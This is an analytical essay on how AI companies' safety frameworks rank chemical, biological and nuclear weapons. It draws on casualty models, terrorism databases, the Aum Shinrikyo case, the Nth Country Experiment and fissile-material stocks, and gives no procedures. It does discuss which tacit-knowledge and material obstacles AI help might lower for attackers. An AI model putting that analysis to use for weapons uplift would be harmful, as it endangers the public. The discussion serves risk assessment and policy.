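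The Sverdlovsk data are a weak basis for such precise work, however. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, witnesses put the deaths at about 105, one article mentioned as many as a thousand, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. No anthrax release has killed people on the scale the models predict, so all the large estimates are extrapolated from small, poorly documented numbers.

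Medical treatment makes an even bigger difference. Wein and his colleagues found that deaths would fall by almost half if nobody had to wait for antibiotics. If nobody had to wait for hospital care either, and hospitals sorted patients by age or symptoms, fewer than 300 people would die. CIDRAP News adds that this would take 75 times as many trained hospital workers, which is unrealistic. Still, 123,400 deaths is about 400 times as many as 300, and that factor is larger than anthrax's corrected lead over sarin. Anthrax victims fall ill after a delay, which gives doctors time to treat them that they rarely have with nerve agents. A comparison of potency that leaves out treatment therefore overstates the difference between anthrax and sarin in a well-prepared city, though perhaps not in an unprepared one.

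Planning scenarios written by US officials rank the weapons differently. Chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, causes more deaths than anthrax or the nerve agent sarin, and pneumonic plague, which spreads from person to person, causes fewer than either. Lawrence Journal-World's *Officials outline scenarios for terror training* reports 17,500 deaths from a chlorine tank explosion, 13,200 from anthrax and 2,500 from pneumonic plague. A Brookings (2016) table of the same scenarios also lists 6,000 deaths from sarin in office buildings, 350 from attacks on petroleum facilities and 150 from blister agents.

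The officials chose the size and setting of each attack, so the figures partly reflect what they wanted emergency services to practise and do not show that chlorine is deadlier than anthrax. But the officials were trying to describe plausible attacks, whereas OTA was comparing efficient ones. At the officials' more modest scale, the circumstances of the attack mattered more than whether the weapon was chemical or biological. The Congressional Research Service's *Small-scale Terrorist Attacks Using Chemical and Biological Agents* reached a compatible view, finding no clear consensus on which agents pose the greatest threat and warning that an agent unsuited to a battlefield could still be powerful against civilians.

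### Which biological weapons the contagion argument covers

The armed forces that built biological weapons mostly avoided contagious agents such as smallpox. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the agents usually considered for warfare were infectious but not contagious, meaning that they multiplied inside a victim without passing to anyone else. OTA notes that a contagious disease might spread too slowly to help in a battle, come back to infect the attacker's own troops and population, or reach neutral countries or allies. So if a safety framework justifies its attention to biology by pointing to contagion, its argument leaves out most of the agents that military planners traditionally considered.

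OTA added that a clandestine terrorist might not care about these problems. The military record is therefore a poor guide to what a small group bent on mass murder would choose, but that doesn't mean such a group could succeed. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from the US defence think tank CSBA, called a contagious and highly virulent engineered agent the most dangerous biological weapon, but probably the least likely one in the near term. Judging whether AI has made such a weapon more likely since then requires evidence about uplift, which estimates of severity don't provide.

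Contagion alone also doesn't put a disease in a different class from chemical weapons. Pneumonic plague is contagious, yet US officials expected it to kill fewer people than sarin in their scenarios. To be in a different class, a disease must keep R above 1 for many rounds of infection after doctors recognize it and start to treat, vaccinate or isolate people. The contagion argument therefore applies to only some contagious agents, which are themselves a subset of biological agents.

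The argument from contagion does not apply to toxins, since they neither multiply nor spread from person to person. Their potency is a reason to worry about them, but the same reason applies to nerve agents. This distinction is often missing from AI documents. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, discuss AI-designed poisons and enhanced pandemic pathogens under a single heading about "Deadly Toxins and Biological Weapons", and they do not rank the two by the harm they could do. A reader could easily conclude that a new toxin might cause a pandemic.

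Anthrax is the hardest case to classify because it belongs with smallpox if the criterion is potency, but it rarely spreads from person to person, so a criterion of contagion would group it with sarin.

### Bhopal as a measure of chemical harm

A chemical does not have to be especially potent to kill thousands of people. On 3 December 1984, a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate over the surrounding homes. This industrial chemical is much less toxic than a nerve agent, but the tank released a great deal of it and many people lived nearby. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Chemical Infrastructure* (2006) puts the immediate deaths at 3,000 to 7,000, the cumulative deaths at 20,000 and the injured at 200,000 to 500,000.

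Bhopal shows that a single chemical event can kill thousands of people within a short time and injure hundreds of thousands, though it was an accident and a deliberate release might do more harm or less. If the threshold is thousands of deaths, Bhopal is a counterexample to Anthropic's argument that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks. The argument holds if the threshold is COVID-19's death toll, since matching even the lower estimate would take 350 disasters with Bhopal's cumulative death toll.

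The Bhopal disaster also shows a gap in the usual threat model. AI companies mostly ask whether a model could help someone create or obtain a chemical weapon. But the chemical at Bhopal was already there in bulk for ordinary commercial reasons, as is the chlorine in the US scenario. Testing whether a model can teach someone to make nerve agents would reveal little about this kind of danger, even though it accounts for the largest chemical death tolls in both the scenarios and the industrial record. Protection against it comes mostly from plant safety, site security and the distance between tanks and homes.

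### How the severity threshold decides the ranking

Contagion and potency operate at different scales, so the case for putting biology first depends on how much harm a weapon must be able to cause before a document counts it. The table shows roughly whether one attack could plausibly cause each level of harm, using the corrected sarin figures and OTA's favourable assumptions about the attacker.

| Severity threshold | Nerve agent or industrial chemical | Anthrax | Contagious disease that sustains itself | One nuclear bomb |
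|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several hundred thousand deaths | No | Yes, if treatment largely fails | Yes | Yes, for a hydrogen bomb |
| The toll of COVID-19 (7–13 million) | No | No | Yes | No |

Every weapon meets the lowest severity threshold, so a company that uses this threshold can't cite severity as a reason to leave chemical weapons out. OpenAI sets its threshold at this level and, consistent with that, still tracks chemical weapons. Severity can justify giving biology more attention, because an anthrax attack or an epidemic could far exceed the threshold, but it would be a weak excuse for having almost no chemical tests.

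If the threshold is set at the harm caused by COVID-19, as Anthropic does for novel weapons, only contagious agents meet it. OTA's highest estimate for anthrax, 3 million deaths in a dense city with ideal weather and no protection, is less than half the lower estimate for the pandemic. Unlike the evidence for the other agents, the evidence for contagious ones comes from arithmetic and natural pandemics, because nobody has ever deliberately caused an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19. It shows that such harm is possible but doesn't establish how likely anyone is to cause it.

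The usual line between chemical and biological weapons is roughly right only if the death threshold is in the middle range. A threshold of several hundred thousand deaths would exclude even a very successful nerve-agent attack but include both anthrax and smallpox, as most people seem to expect of a category called "biological weapons". Toxins would still be in the wrong group. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has chosen a threshold in this range, although both use categories that would suit one.

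The kind of harm a threshold counts can matter as much as how high the threshold is. The blister-agent scenario in the table from Brookings has 150 deaths and 70,000 people in hospital, so it would fail a threshold of 1,000 deaths but could meet one that includes grave injuries, as OpenAI's does. Biological attacks are more likely to meet a threshold based on economic damage. *Anthrax revisited* cites a CDC model in which an anthrax attack costs $26.2 billion for every 100,000 people exposed. Exposing a million people would therefore cost about $262 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's alternative threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. In the US scenarios, the sarin attack kills 6,000 people but causes $300 million in economic damage, roughly a thousandth of the anthrax figure.

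## What past attacks show about chemical and biological casualties

The estimates that anthrax and contagious diseases would cause far more casualties than nerve agents come from models. In actual attacks over the past fifty years, terrorists have used chemical weapons much more often than biological ones and have killed far more people with them. Anyone who ranks biological weapons above chemical ones therefore has to explain why future attacks would be different.

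### Counts of attacks and deaths

Most of the figures come from two databases at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. One of them, the Global Terrorism Database, covers all kinds of terrorism since 1970. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) counts 390 CBRN attacks up to 2018, less than 0.3 percent of the attacks in the database.

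The other database, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, covers only CBRN events. In *Pick Your POICN*, Binder and Ackerman (2021) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017, because most earlier research relied on theory or a few famous cases. It has a wider scope than the terrorism database because it includes failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" as well as attacks. START has since extended it and renamed it the Violent Non-State Actor (VNSA) CBRN Event Database. In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analysed the version that runs to 2020.

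| | Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2018 | VNSA CBRN Event Database, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Attacks | Attacks, failed attempts, plots and threats |
| Chemical | 347 attacks, 921 deaths, 13,361 injuries | 434 events, 965 deaths, 7,540 injuries |
| Biological | 31 attacks, 9 deaths, 806 injuries | 123 events, 19 deaths, 59 injuries |
| Radiological | 12 attacks, no deaths or injuries | 57 events, no deaths, 50 injuries |
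| Nuclear | None | 18 events, no deaths or injuries |

On both counts, chemical weapons rank above biological weapons in frequency, total deaths and deaths per event. In the terrorism database, chemical attacks killed an average of 2.7 people and biological attacks 0.3. All 347 chemical attacks together killed fewer than 1,000 people, the threshold for a single catastrophic event in the UK's risk register.

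Injuries are more even, at an average of 39 per chemical attack and 26 per biological attack, but a few events dominate both averages. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 5,500 of the chemical injuries. Most of the biological injuries probably come from a 1984 attack in which followers of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. The VNSA database starts too late to include that attack, which would explain why it records so few biological injuries.

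The number of deaths is also uncertain. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a newer version of the VNSA database with 593 events up to 2024, and counts 546 people known to have died from the agents themselves. That is far below the 965 chemical deaths in the 2023 analysis, even though the newer version covers more events. The most likely reason is that the higher figure includes people killed by explosives. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq attached chlorine to bombs. Peter Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that a former CIA officer who worked against the group told him people were dying from the blasts and nobody from the chlorine. Binder could not tell how many people the agent had killed in 28 attacks, so 546 is probably too low. Even so, the gap between deaths from chemical and biological weapons is smaller than the published totals suggest.

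Binder's figures also show how often plots turn into attacks. About 456 of the 593 events involved a chemical agent, as did about 237 of the 284 attacks or attempted attacks, so roughly half of the chemical plots led to an attack or an attempt. About 132 events and 28 attacks or attempts involved a biological agent, so only one in five biological plots got as far. The comparison is rough because 51 events involved both kinds of agent, but it suggests that people who plan a biological attack give up, fail or get arrested much more often than people who plan a chemical one.

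START classes toxins as biological weapons, although they behave like chemical ones. Half of the biological events in its database involved toxins, mostly ricin, and so did every biological attack or attempted attack since 2011.

Chemical attacks have also become rarer, falling from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021 (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025, *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*). The earlier peaks came from a few organizations: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. At least 43 percent of the attacks in Binder's data took place during an active insurgency. The typical chemical attacker has therefore been an armed group in a war zone rather than the novice with a chatbot whom AI companies have in mind.

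People closer to that description appear mainly in records of ordinary crime, which the VNSA database leaves out. Binder reports that 12 individuals with criminal motives carried out attacks that each killed at least five people, 203 in all, and that only one of the 12 was known to have an advanced education. Poisoning on that scale evidently doesn't require much expertise, so AI would add little. AI might matter in helping an attacker kill hundreds or thousands of people instead of a handful, which no individual in the database has done.

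Both databases rely on public sources and so miss attacks in countries with a controlled press. In China, for example, 22 of the 24 recorded events date from 1998, when the government reported them as the work of a single group. The United States, which has open courts, accounts for a fifth of all events. The missing attacks could change the totals considerably, but the chemical total would remain higher than the biological one unless the databases missed a much larger share of biological attacks.

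### Why Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with sarin and failed with biology

Aum Shinrikyo is the best case for comparing chemical and biological weapons because the same people tried both with the same money. The group began in the 1980s and by 1995 was an apocalyptic cult with about 10,000 members in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should bring on the end of the world. The cult recruited scientists, spent millions of dollars on weapons and bought land in Australia to look for uranium.

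Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme concentrated on anthrax and botulinum toxin. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that the cult released large quantities of what it had made in and around Tokyo, and that apparently nobody fell ill, including members who exposed themselves by accident. Its chemical programme did kill people. According to *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, the cult's sarin killed eight people and injured about 140 in Matsumoto in June 1994. The Tokyo subway attack the following March killed 13 and injured more than 5,800, counting everyone who received benefits under a victims' compensation law. The cult also murdered one man with the nerve agent VX.

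One explanation is that biological weapons are harder to develop. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and letters with former leaders of the cult to study its chemical and biological programmes. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the project, said at its launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, agrees that tacit knowledge mattered more in the biological programme. He thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain of either organism, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at growing it, protecting its own members or spreading the result. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their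 time.

The other explanation is that Aum lacked a particular skill that someone else could have supplied. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology but had no experience with bacteria. Bleek calls the cult's approach bungling and warns that a later group might be less inept. This explanation is the more alarming one for AI risk, because a good language model offers roughly what a patient adviser with a broad knowledge of microbiology would.

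Which explanation is right depends on what kind of tacit knowledge the cult lacked. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and an AI assistant would barely affect it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that an expert could put into words but nobody has bothered to write down. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. AI might supply much of the weak and communal kinds. Aum's lead biologist failed despite having access to relevant published methods, so more published information would not have saved the programme, but an adviser who could spot his mistakes might have. Danzig's "hands-on feel" sounds mostly somatic, and Bleek's list of obstacles mixes all three kinds.

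Lack of skill could also explain the limits of Aum's sarin attack, so it is a weaker reason to focus on biological weapons than it first appears. *AI and Cheap Weapons* notes that the sarin used in the subway was too impure to kill on a massive scale, and argues that with technical help all of the cult's weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal". That is hard to believe for sarin, since three orders of magnitude would mean 13,000 deaths from one subway attack, but a tenfold increase is easy to imagine. If a lack of expertise limited Aum, an AI model that provided that expertise would have made both its chemical and biological programmes more dangerous, and the chemical programme was much closer to working.

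The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, don't help us choose between the explanations either. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US government biodefence researcher. He had the skill that Aum lacked, but he also had a secure laboratory and a supply of the organism. So although his case shows that an expert insider can carry out a biological attack, we can't infer from it what a novice with expert advice could do in a makeshift laboratory.

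Neither Aum nor Ivins used a contagious agent. Nearly all of the 31 biological attacks in the terrorism database also used noncontagious agents, with anthrax accounting for 20 and salmonella and ricin for most of the rest. The record is therefore fairly good evidence about biological weapons that, like chemical ones, don't spread from person to person, and it suggests that they have been overrated as tools for terrorists, but it is poor evidence about contagious diseases. An attacker using a contagious disease would still have to obtain and handle a living organism, and it is somewhat reassuring that Aum had trouble doing so. But the attacker might not need to make much of it or spread it widely, which would reduce two of the obstacles on Bleek's list.

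### Chemical weapons in the hands of states

Neither database includes attacks by governments, which have used chemical weapons on a scale that no terrorist group has approached. Iraq used mustard and nerve agents against Iranian troops for much of the 1980–1988 war. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons, and most estimates of the dead range from about 3,200 to 5,000. In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The US government blamed the Syrian government and put the deaths at 1,429, though other counts were considerably lower.

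The Tokyo and Ghouta attacks used the same nerve agent, yet by the American figure Ghouta killed about 110 times as many people. A state can make more of an agent, make it purer and deliver it with military weapons. Expert advice might help a small group make a purer agent, but it wouldn't give the group a factory or rockets. The Islamic State fell between a small group and a state. As Bergen notes, it had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but it produced only crude chlorine devices and weak mustard gas.

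The chemical attack on Halabja killed about as many people as the Bhopal disaster did immediately. Deliberate chemical attacks have therefore reached the thousands of deaths at which OpenAI sets its severity threshold, but only with an air force. This supports the premise that there is a limit to how many people a chemical attack can kill. In practice, states have killed at most several thousand people in a chemical attack, and most terrorists at most a few dozen.

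States have killed thousands with biological weapons as well. Tin and colleagues (2023) write that the Japanese army poisoned more than 1,000 wells in Chinese villages during the Second World War to study cholera and typhus. So even for attacks by states, the record doesn't show that biological weapons kill far more people than chemical weapons, and the case for ranking them as far more dangerous rests on a kind of attack that nobody has carried out.

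### How unlikely a pandemic attack would have to be

Suppose chemical attacks kill 20 people every five years, or four a year on average, and a deliberate pandemic would kill 10 million. The pandemic causes the same average number of deaths if its annual probability is 1 in 2.5 million. If the probability is higher, the pandemic is the greater danger by this measure, even if almost every century has chemical attacks and no pandemic attack.

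A pandemic attack could be very unlikely and still match past chemical attacks in expected deaths per year. The terrorism database records 921 chemical deaths, or about 19 a year, which a pandemic attack would match at an annual probability of about 1 in 530,000. Adding the highest estimates for Halabja and Ghouta raises the average to 150 deaths a year and the probability needed to match it to about 1 in 67,000.

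Fifty years without a pandemic attack can't show whether the true probability is above or below such numbers. Even if the chance had been 6 percent every year, there was about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attack in fifty years. So the record is good evidence against annual probabilities above roughly 6 percent, but very little evidence about lower ones. Six percent is 150,000 times the break-even point in the first example. For annual probabilities up to 6 percent, the average toll of pandemic attacks could be anything from almost nothing to 600,000 deaths a year.

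Forecasters who leave out the worst case get a very different answer. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. From such data, it assumes about one incident a year, with up to tens of deaths. This is a sensible summary of past attacks, but because it is based only on them, it can't include an event that hasn't happened yet.

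In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, Walsh (2024) estimates the expected deaths from a biological attack, and the result depends heavily on the assumed toll. He took the scores that experts had given to written answers in an OpenAI exercise, treated them as the chances of completing each of five steps in an attack, and multiplied them together. He then assumed, purely for illustration, that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. This gave an expected toll of 500 deaths for people with only the internet and 1,700 for people who also had a chatbot. With an assumed toll of 10 million, the same method gives 50,000 and 170,000. The scores for written answers also don't measure the chance of success in a laboratory, and the method assumes that someone has already decided to attack.

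A fair comparison would also include a worst case for chemical weapons. The corrected sarin estimates allow for a military-scale nerve agent attack that kills 50,000 people in an unprotected city. If the annual chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000, it would add an average of 50 deaths a year. A pandemic attack that killed 10 million people would add as many at an annual chance of 1 in 200,000. A small probability is still enough to give biological weapons the higher expected death toll, but the probabilities for both kinds of attack are guesses.

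### Whether to trust a judgement about something that has never happened

The best argument for accepting the companies' ranking is that it doesn't require a precise estimate. The low end of Anthropic's August 2026 range for novel weapons is a 1 in 20,000 chance per decade. At 10 million deaths, that averages 50 deaths a year, which is higher than the recorded rate for chemical terrorism. Biological weapons would still rank first if the true risk were half Anthropic's estimate.

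Past attacks may also be becoming a worse guide to future ones. Bergen, who is sceptical of earlier alarms, cites Stanford scientists who announced in August 2026 that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses. Those viruses don't cause disease in people, and making them took a specialized laboratory. He also cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. The group's use of AI didn't involve biological weapons, but it shows that terrorists adopt AI tools. The absence of attacks in decades when the skills were rare is weaker evidence about a period when those skills may be more common.

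But people have made confident judgements about this subject before and been wrong. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), senior American officials and political scientists predicted after the Tokyo attack that there would be a mass-casualty attack with one of the four weapons within five or ten years. The databases contain no attack on the scale they feared. Overestimating a rare danger can also lead to deaths, as in Bergen's larger example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration justified the invasion partly by the fear that Saddam Hussein would give such weapons to terrorists. The feared weapons didn't exist, and the war killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians.

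The failed predictions are weaker evidence against the ranking than they seem, though. Expecting an attack within ten years means giving it a chance of several percent a year. The record counts against a chance that high, but the ranking holds even at 1 in 100,000, which the record doesn't rule out or make less likely. The failures do reduce confidence in the people making the estimates, who had evidently misjudged how terrorists choose their weapons.

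Most terrorists want a weapon that works. The gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016 without any training from a terrorist group, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax after a career in the field. Binder found that 12 of the 32 CBRN plots known to have been abandoned by their plotters led to a plot with conventional weapons. A pandemic would be an especially strange choice for a group with political aims, because it would kill the group's own supporters. The people who might want one are a small number of apocalyptic believers like Asahara, and the probability of such an attack depends on how many there are and how competent they can become. Judging by Binder's data, such attackers generally have little chemical or biological skill. Their lack of skill has been reassuring so far, but it is the part of the problem AI is most likely to change.

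Bergen ends up taking the new warnings seriously because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than from politicians, which is a weak reason. Those leaders know what their models can do but have no special knowledge of what terrorists want or how often laboratory work fails. Measurements of AI assistance would be better evidence, and they don't uniformly point to biology. Gupta and colleagues studied all four weapon types and confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

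The expected-deaths argument also applies to nuclear weapons. If an atomic bomb would kill 50,000 people, an annual probability of 1 in 12,500 is enough to match four deaths a year from chemical attacks. No terrorist has ever set one off, but fifty years without a nuclear attack doesn't rule out a probability that low, any more than fifty years without a deliberate pandemic does. Anyone who ranks biological weapons above chemical weapons because of this calculation therefore needs a different reason to give nuclear weapons only a footnote.

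## Whether materials and state controls, rather than knowledge, hold back nuclear weapons

A short entry for nuclear weapons could still make sense if AI does almost nothing to raise the probability of an atomic bombing, even if an annual probability of 1 in 12,500 would be enough to match the average toll of chemical terrorism. Anthropic thinks AI adds this little because people who want a nuclear weapon lack materials more than knowledge. The evidence for this is strong for terrorists but weaker for governments, because a government without fissile material usually lacks the skill to make it, which is a kind of knowledge.

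### Why fissile material is hard to get

Nuclear weapons usually use highly enriched uranium or plutonium as their fissile material. Governments make highly enriched uranium by raising the share of one scarce isotope in natural uranium. They make plutonium in a reactor and then separate it from the used fuel.

Either route takes an industrial plant. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory estimated what a small country would have to spend, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified US records. The plant would cost about $60 million, more than half a billion dollars in today's money, and running it would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The laboratory called plutonium production "the major expense" of the whole weapon. The team Anthropic has in mind, with a few million dollars, could not pay for such a plant.

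Size also makes these plants hard to hide. Enrichment and plutonium separation either give off detectable emissions or need large, observable buildings (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). But the last stages of building a weapon can take place in a small laboratory, so inspectors and intelligence agencies watch for the production of material. They would have much less to look for if someone found an inconspicuous way to make it.

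The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades. The US government published an official account of its wartime bomb project in 1945, and a large open literature on reactors and nuclear physics followed.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing how far a newcomer could get with that literature. Officials were worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would be next to get the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon from unclassified sources, and a third, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965. None of them had worked on weapons. They could ask the laboratory's staff to run calculations and experiments, but the staff could also use only open information. Managers isolated the three from their colleagues and made everyone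 communicate in writing, so that nobody's reaction could reveal a secret.

The physicists finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which went into writing reports. The laboratory then assessed their design in a hypothetical test. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

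Whether Frank was right is still unclear. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that censors removed the passages that would settle it. In the surviving lines, the laboratory's reviewers write that their own, better calculations disagreed with the physicists' numbers, and that confidence in the expected yield "would seem" unwarranted. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suspected that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. A report that the government has since declassified, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, supports a more favourable view. In it, Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that its success was not secret. A State Department notice from the same period also called the design workable. But neither statement includes numbers, and nobody built the device.

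Even a complete success would support only part of the premise. The laboratory called producing nuclear material the "first major technical problem" but excluded it from the experiment, along with engineering and fabrication. The experiment tested how hard it was to design a weapon on paper, and found that three able people could probably do it. It couldn't show that material is the bigger obstacle, because nobody had to obtain any.

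When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American doctorates. He also doubted that documents alone could pass on the ability to build a weapon. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but the understanding behind them was at least as important and much harder to pass on.

### What happened when states already had the material

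If material were the only serious obstacle, anyone who had it should have been able to build a bomb quickly. A few states and one laboratory have had the material. The cases below come from the historian Michael Dennis, who wrote *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* for a CIA journal, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who wrote *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. Both are sceptical that bombs are easy to build.

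| Who | What they had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore laboratory, early 1950s | American material and all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory | Its first two test weapons failed |
| India, from 1964 | Ready access to separated fissile material | First explosion ten years later |
| Pakistan, from 1982 | A Chinese blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, if news reports are right | Little or no gain in speed |
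| Iraq, 1990 | A small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied | Almost no progress on a single bomb |

In each of these cases, something other than a lack of knowledge may explain the delay or failure. Livermore's designers were testing new ideas instead of copying a weapon that worked. India described its project as a peaceful explosive and had political reasons to hesitate. Iraq had only the few months between its invasion of Kuwait and the war that followed. Pakistan wanted its own production line, so a gift of material for two bombs would not have been enough. Still, all four had material and either took longer than they had hoped or failed, which is hard to explain if knowledge was no obstacle.

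The missing knowledge was mostly tacit. Dennis reports that American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. The Soviet Union had detailed documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it still took four years to build the nuclear industry needed to use them, slightly longer than the Americans had taken without any plans. In Dennis's view, missing skills slow a determined state but don't stop it.

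Hymans counts 17 serious national projects to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and Iran's was undecided. Those three took about 17 years on average, ranging from five for South Africa to 29 for North Korea. If technical information were the main barrier, one would expect the later projects to have done better, because that information became steadily easier to find.

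Hymans blames management for the failure of nuclear weapons projects. Successful projects let scientists run their own work, even in Mao's China, where the general in charge of the bomb protected his experts from politics. In failed projects, leaders interfered, rewarded loyalty and set teams against each other. His clearest example is Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium of its own, though former CIA director George Tenet had said that anyone with a hundred million dollars could become a nuclear power.

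This helps explain why materials are scarce, even though it looks like a rebuttal of the claim about them. Iraq failed at making the material, which Hymans himself notes experts generally regard as the "hardest" part of the job. Uranium ore is not especially rare. A government can buy or mine it and put up buildings, but then it lacks people who can keep the machinery running for months without breaking down. For a state, then, the shortage of fissile material is partly a shortage of skill, so help with engineering could in principle ease both. Materials and knowledge are not separate barriers for a government that means to make its own fissile material, though the premise that materials matter more than knowledge treats them that way.

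### Treaties, inspections and their failures

Nuclear weapons are technically difficult to build, and governments have added legal and physical controls. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the sites a state has declared, read operating records, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has diverted material. Supplier countries restrict exports of sensitive equipment, and owners of nuclear material are supposed to guard and track it. Some governments have also used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, and the United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

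Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but controls may not be the main reason. In the inspection system's worst failure, Iraq ran a large secret weapons project during the 1980s at undeclared sites, with equipment bought abroad. According to Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew about the project until they came across it at the end of the 1991 Gulf War. Although the controls had failed, Iraq still had no bomb. Hymans concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not deserve most of the credit for the slowdown in proliferation, since projects were already struggling in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections were weak.

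Hymans probably underestimates the controls. A state that has to hide its plants and buy parts through middlemen pays more and gets worse equipment, and he lists Iraq's dependence on unreliable foreign suppliers among the reasons its nuclear program failed. Inspections have also improved. After 1991 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

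The case of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exposed a different weakness, which was that export controls had failed to stop the spread of either knowledge or machines. According to press accounts that Dennis cites, Pakistan learned to enrich uranium through Khan's work at the European enrichment company URENCO. Khan later ran a black-market network and apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons.

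Pakistan had scientists who could use what Khan brought, and it became a nuclear power. In Libya, it was unclear who could have operated the equipment, and the government gave up in 2003, 33 years after it had started. Pakistan's case challenges the premise more, because it shows that knowledge and equipment together can get a competent state past the material barrier. Libya's case suggests that an incompetent state may fail even if it buys the factory.

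### How much material exists and how much has gone missing

Fissile material is scarce only for those without existing stocks. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates the world stock at the beginning of 2025.

| Material | World stock (tonnes) | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons |
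|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 1,100 | 140 |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 430 |
| Total | 1,810 | 1,240 | 570 |

A single nuclear bomb takes kilograms of fissile material, and one ten-thousandth of the world stock would be 181 kilograms. The material barrier therefore depends on owners keeping track of very small fractions of what they have. Estimates of the world stock are not precise to one ten-thousandth, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that nuclear-armed states are becoming less open about their arsenals.

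International inspectors see little of this material. IPFM's figures add up to about 165 tonnes of plutonium and 8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium under international safeguards or some other form of monitoring, less than a tenth of the total. That includes 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor but probably no longer inspects. Security for the rest depends on the guards and bookkeeping of the states that own it, mostly Russia and the United States.

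Plans to shrink the stock of weapons material have also stalled. In 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry, and Russia formally left an agreement that both countries would dispose of weapons plutonium. India, Pakistan and probably Israel are still making more material for weapons.

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents involving nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), the database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. About 14 percent involved nuclear material, a category that includes ordinary uranium that nobody could make a bomb from. Most seizures of potentially weapon-usable material involved only grams. A few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

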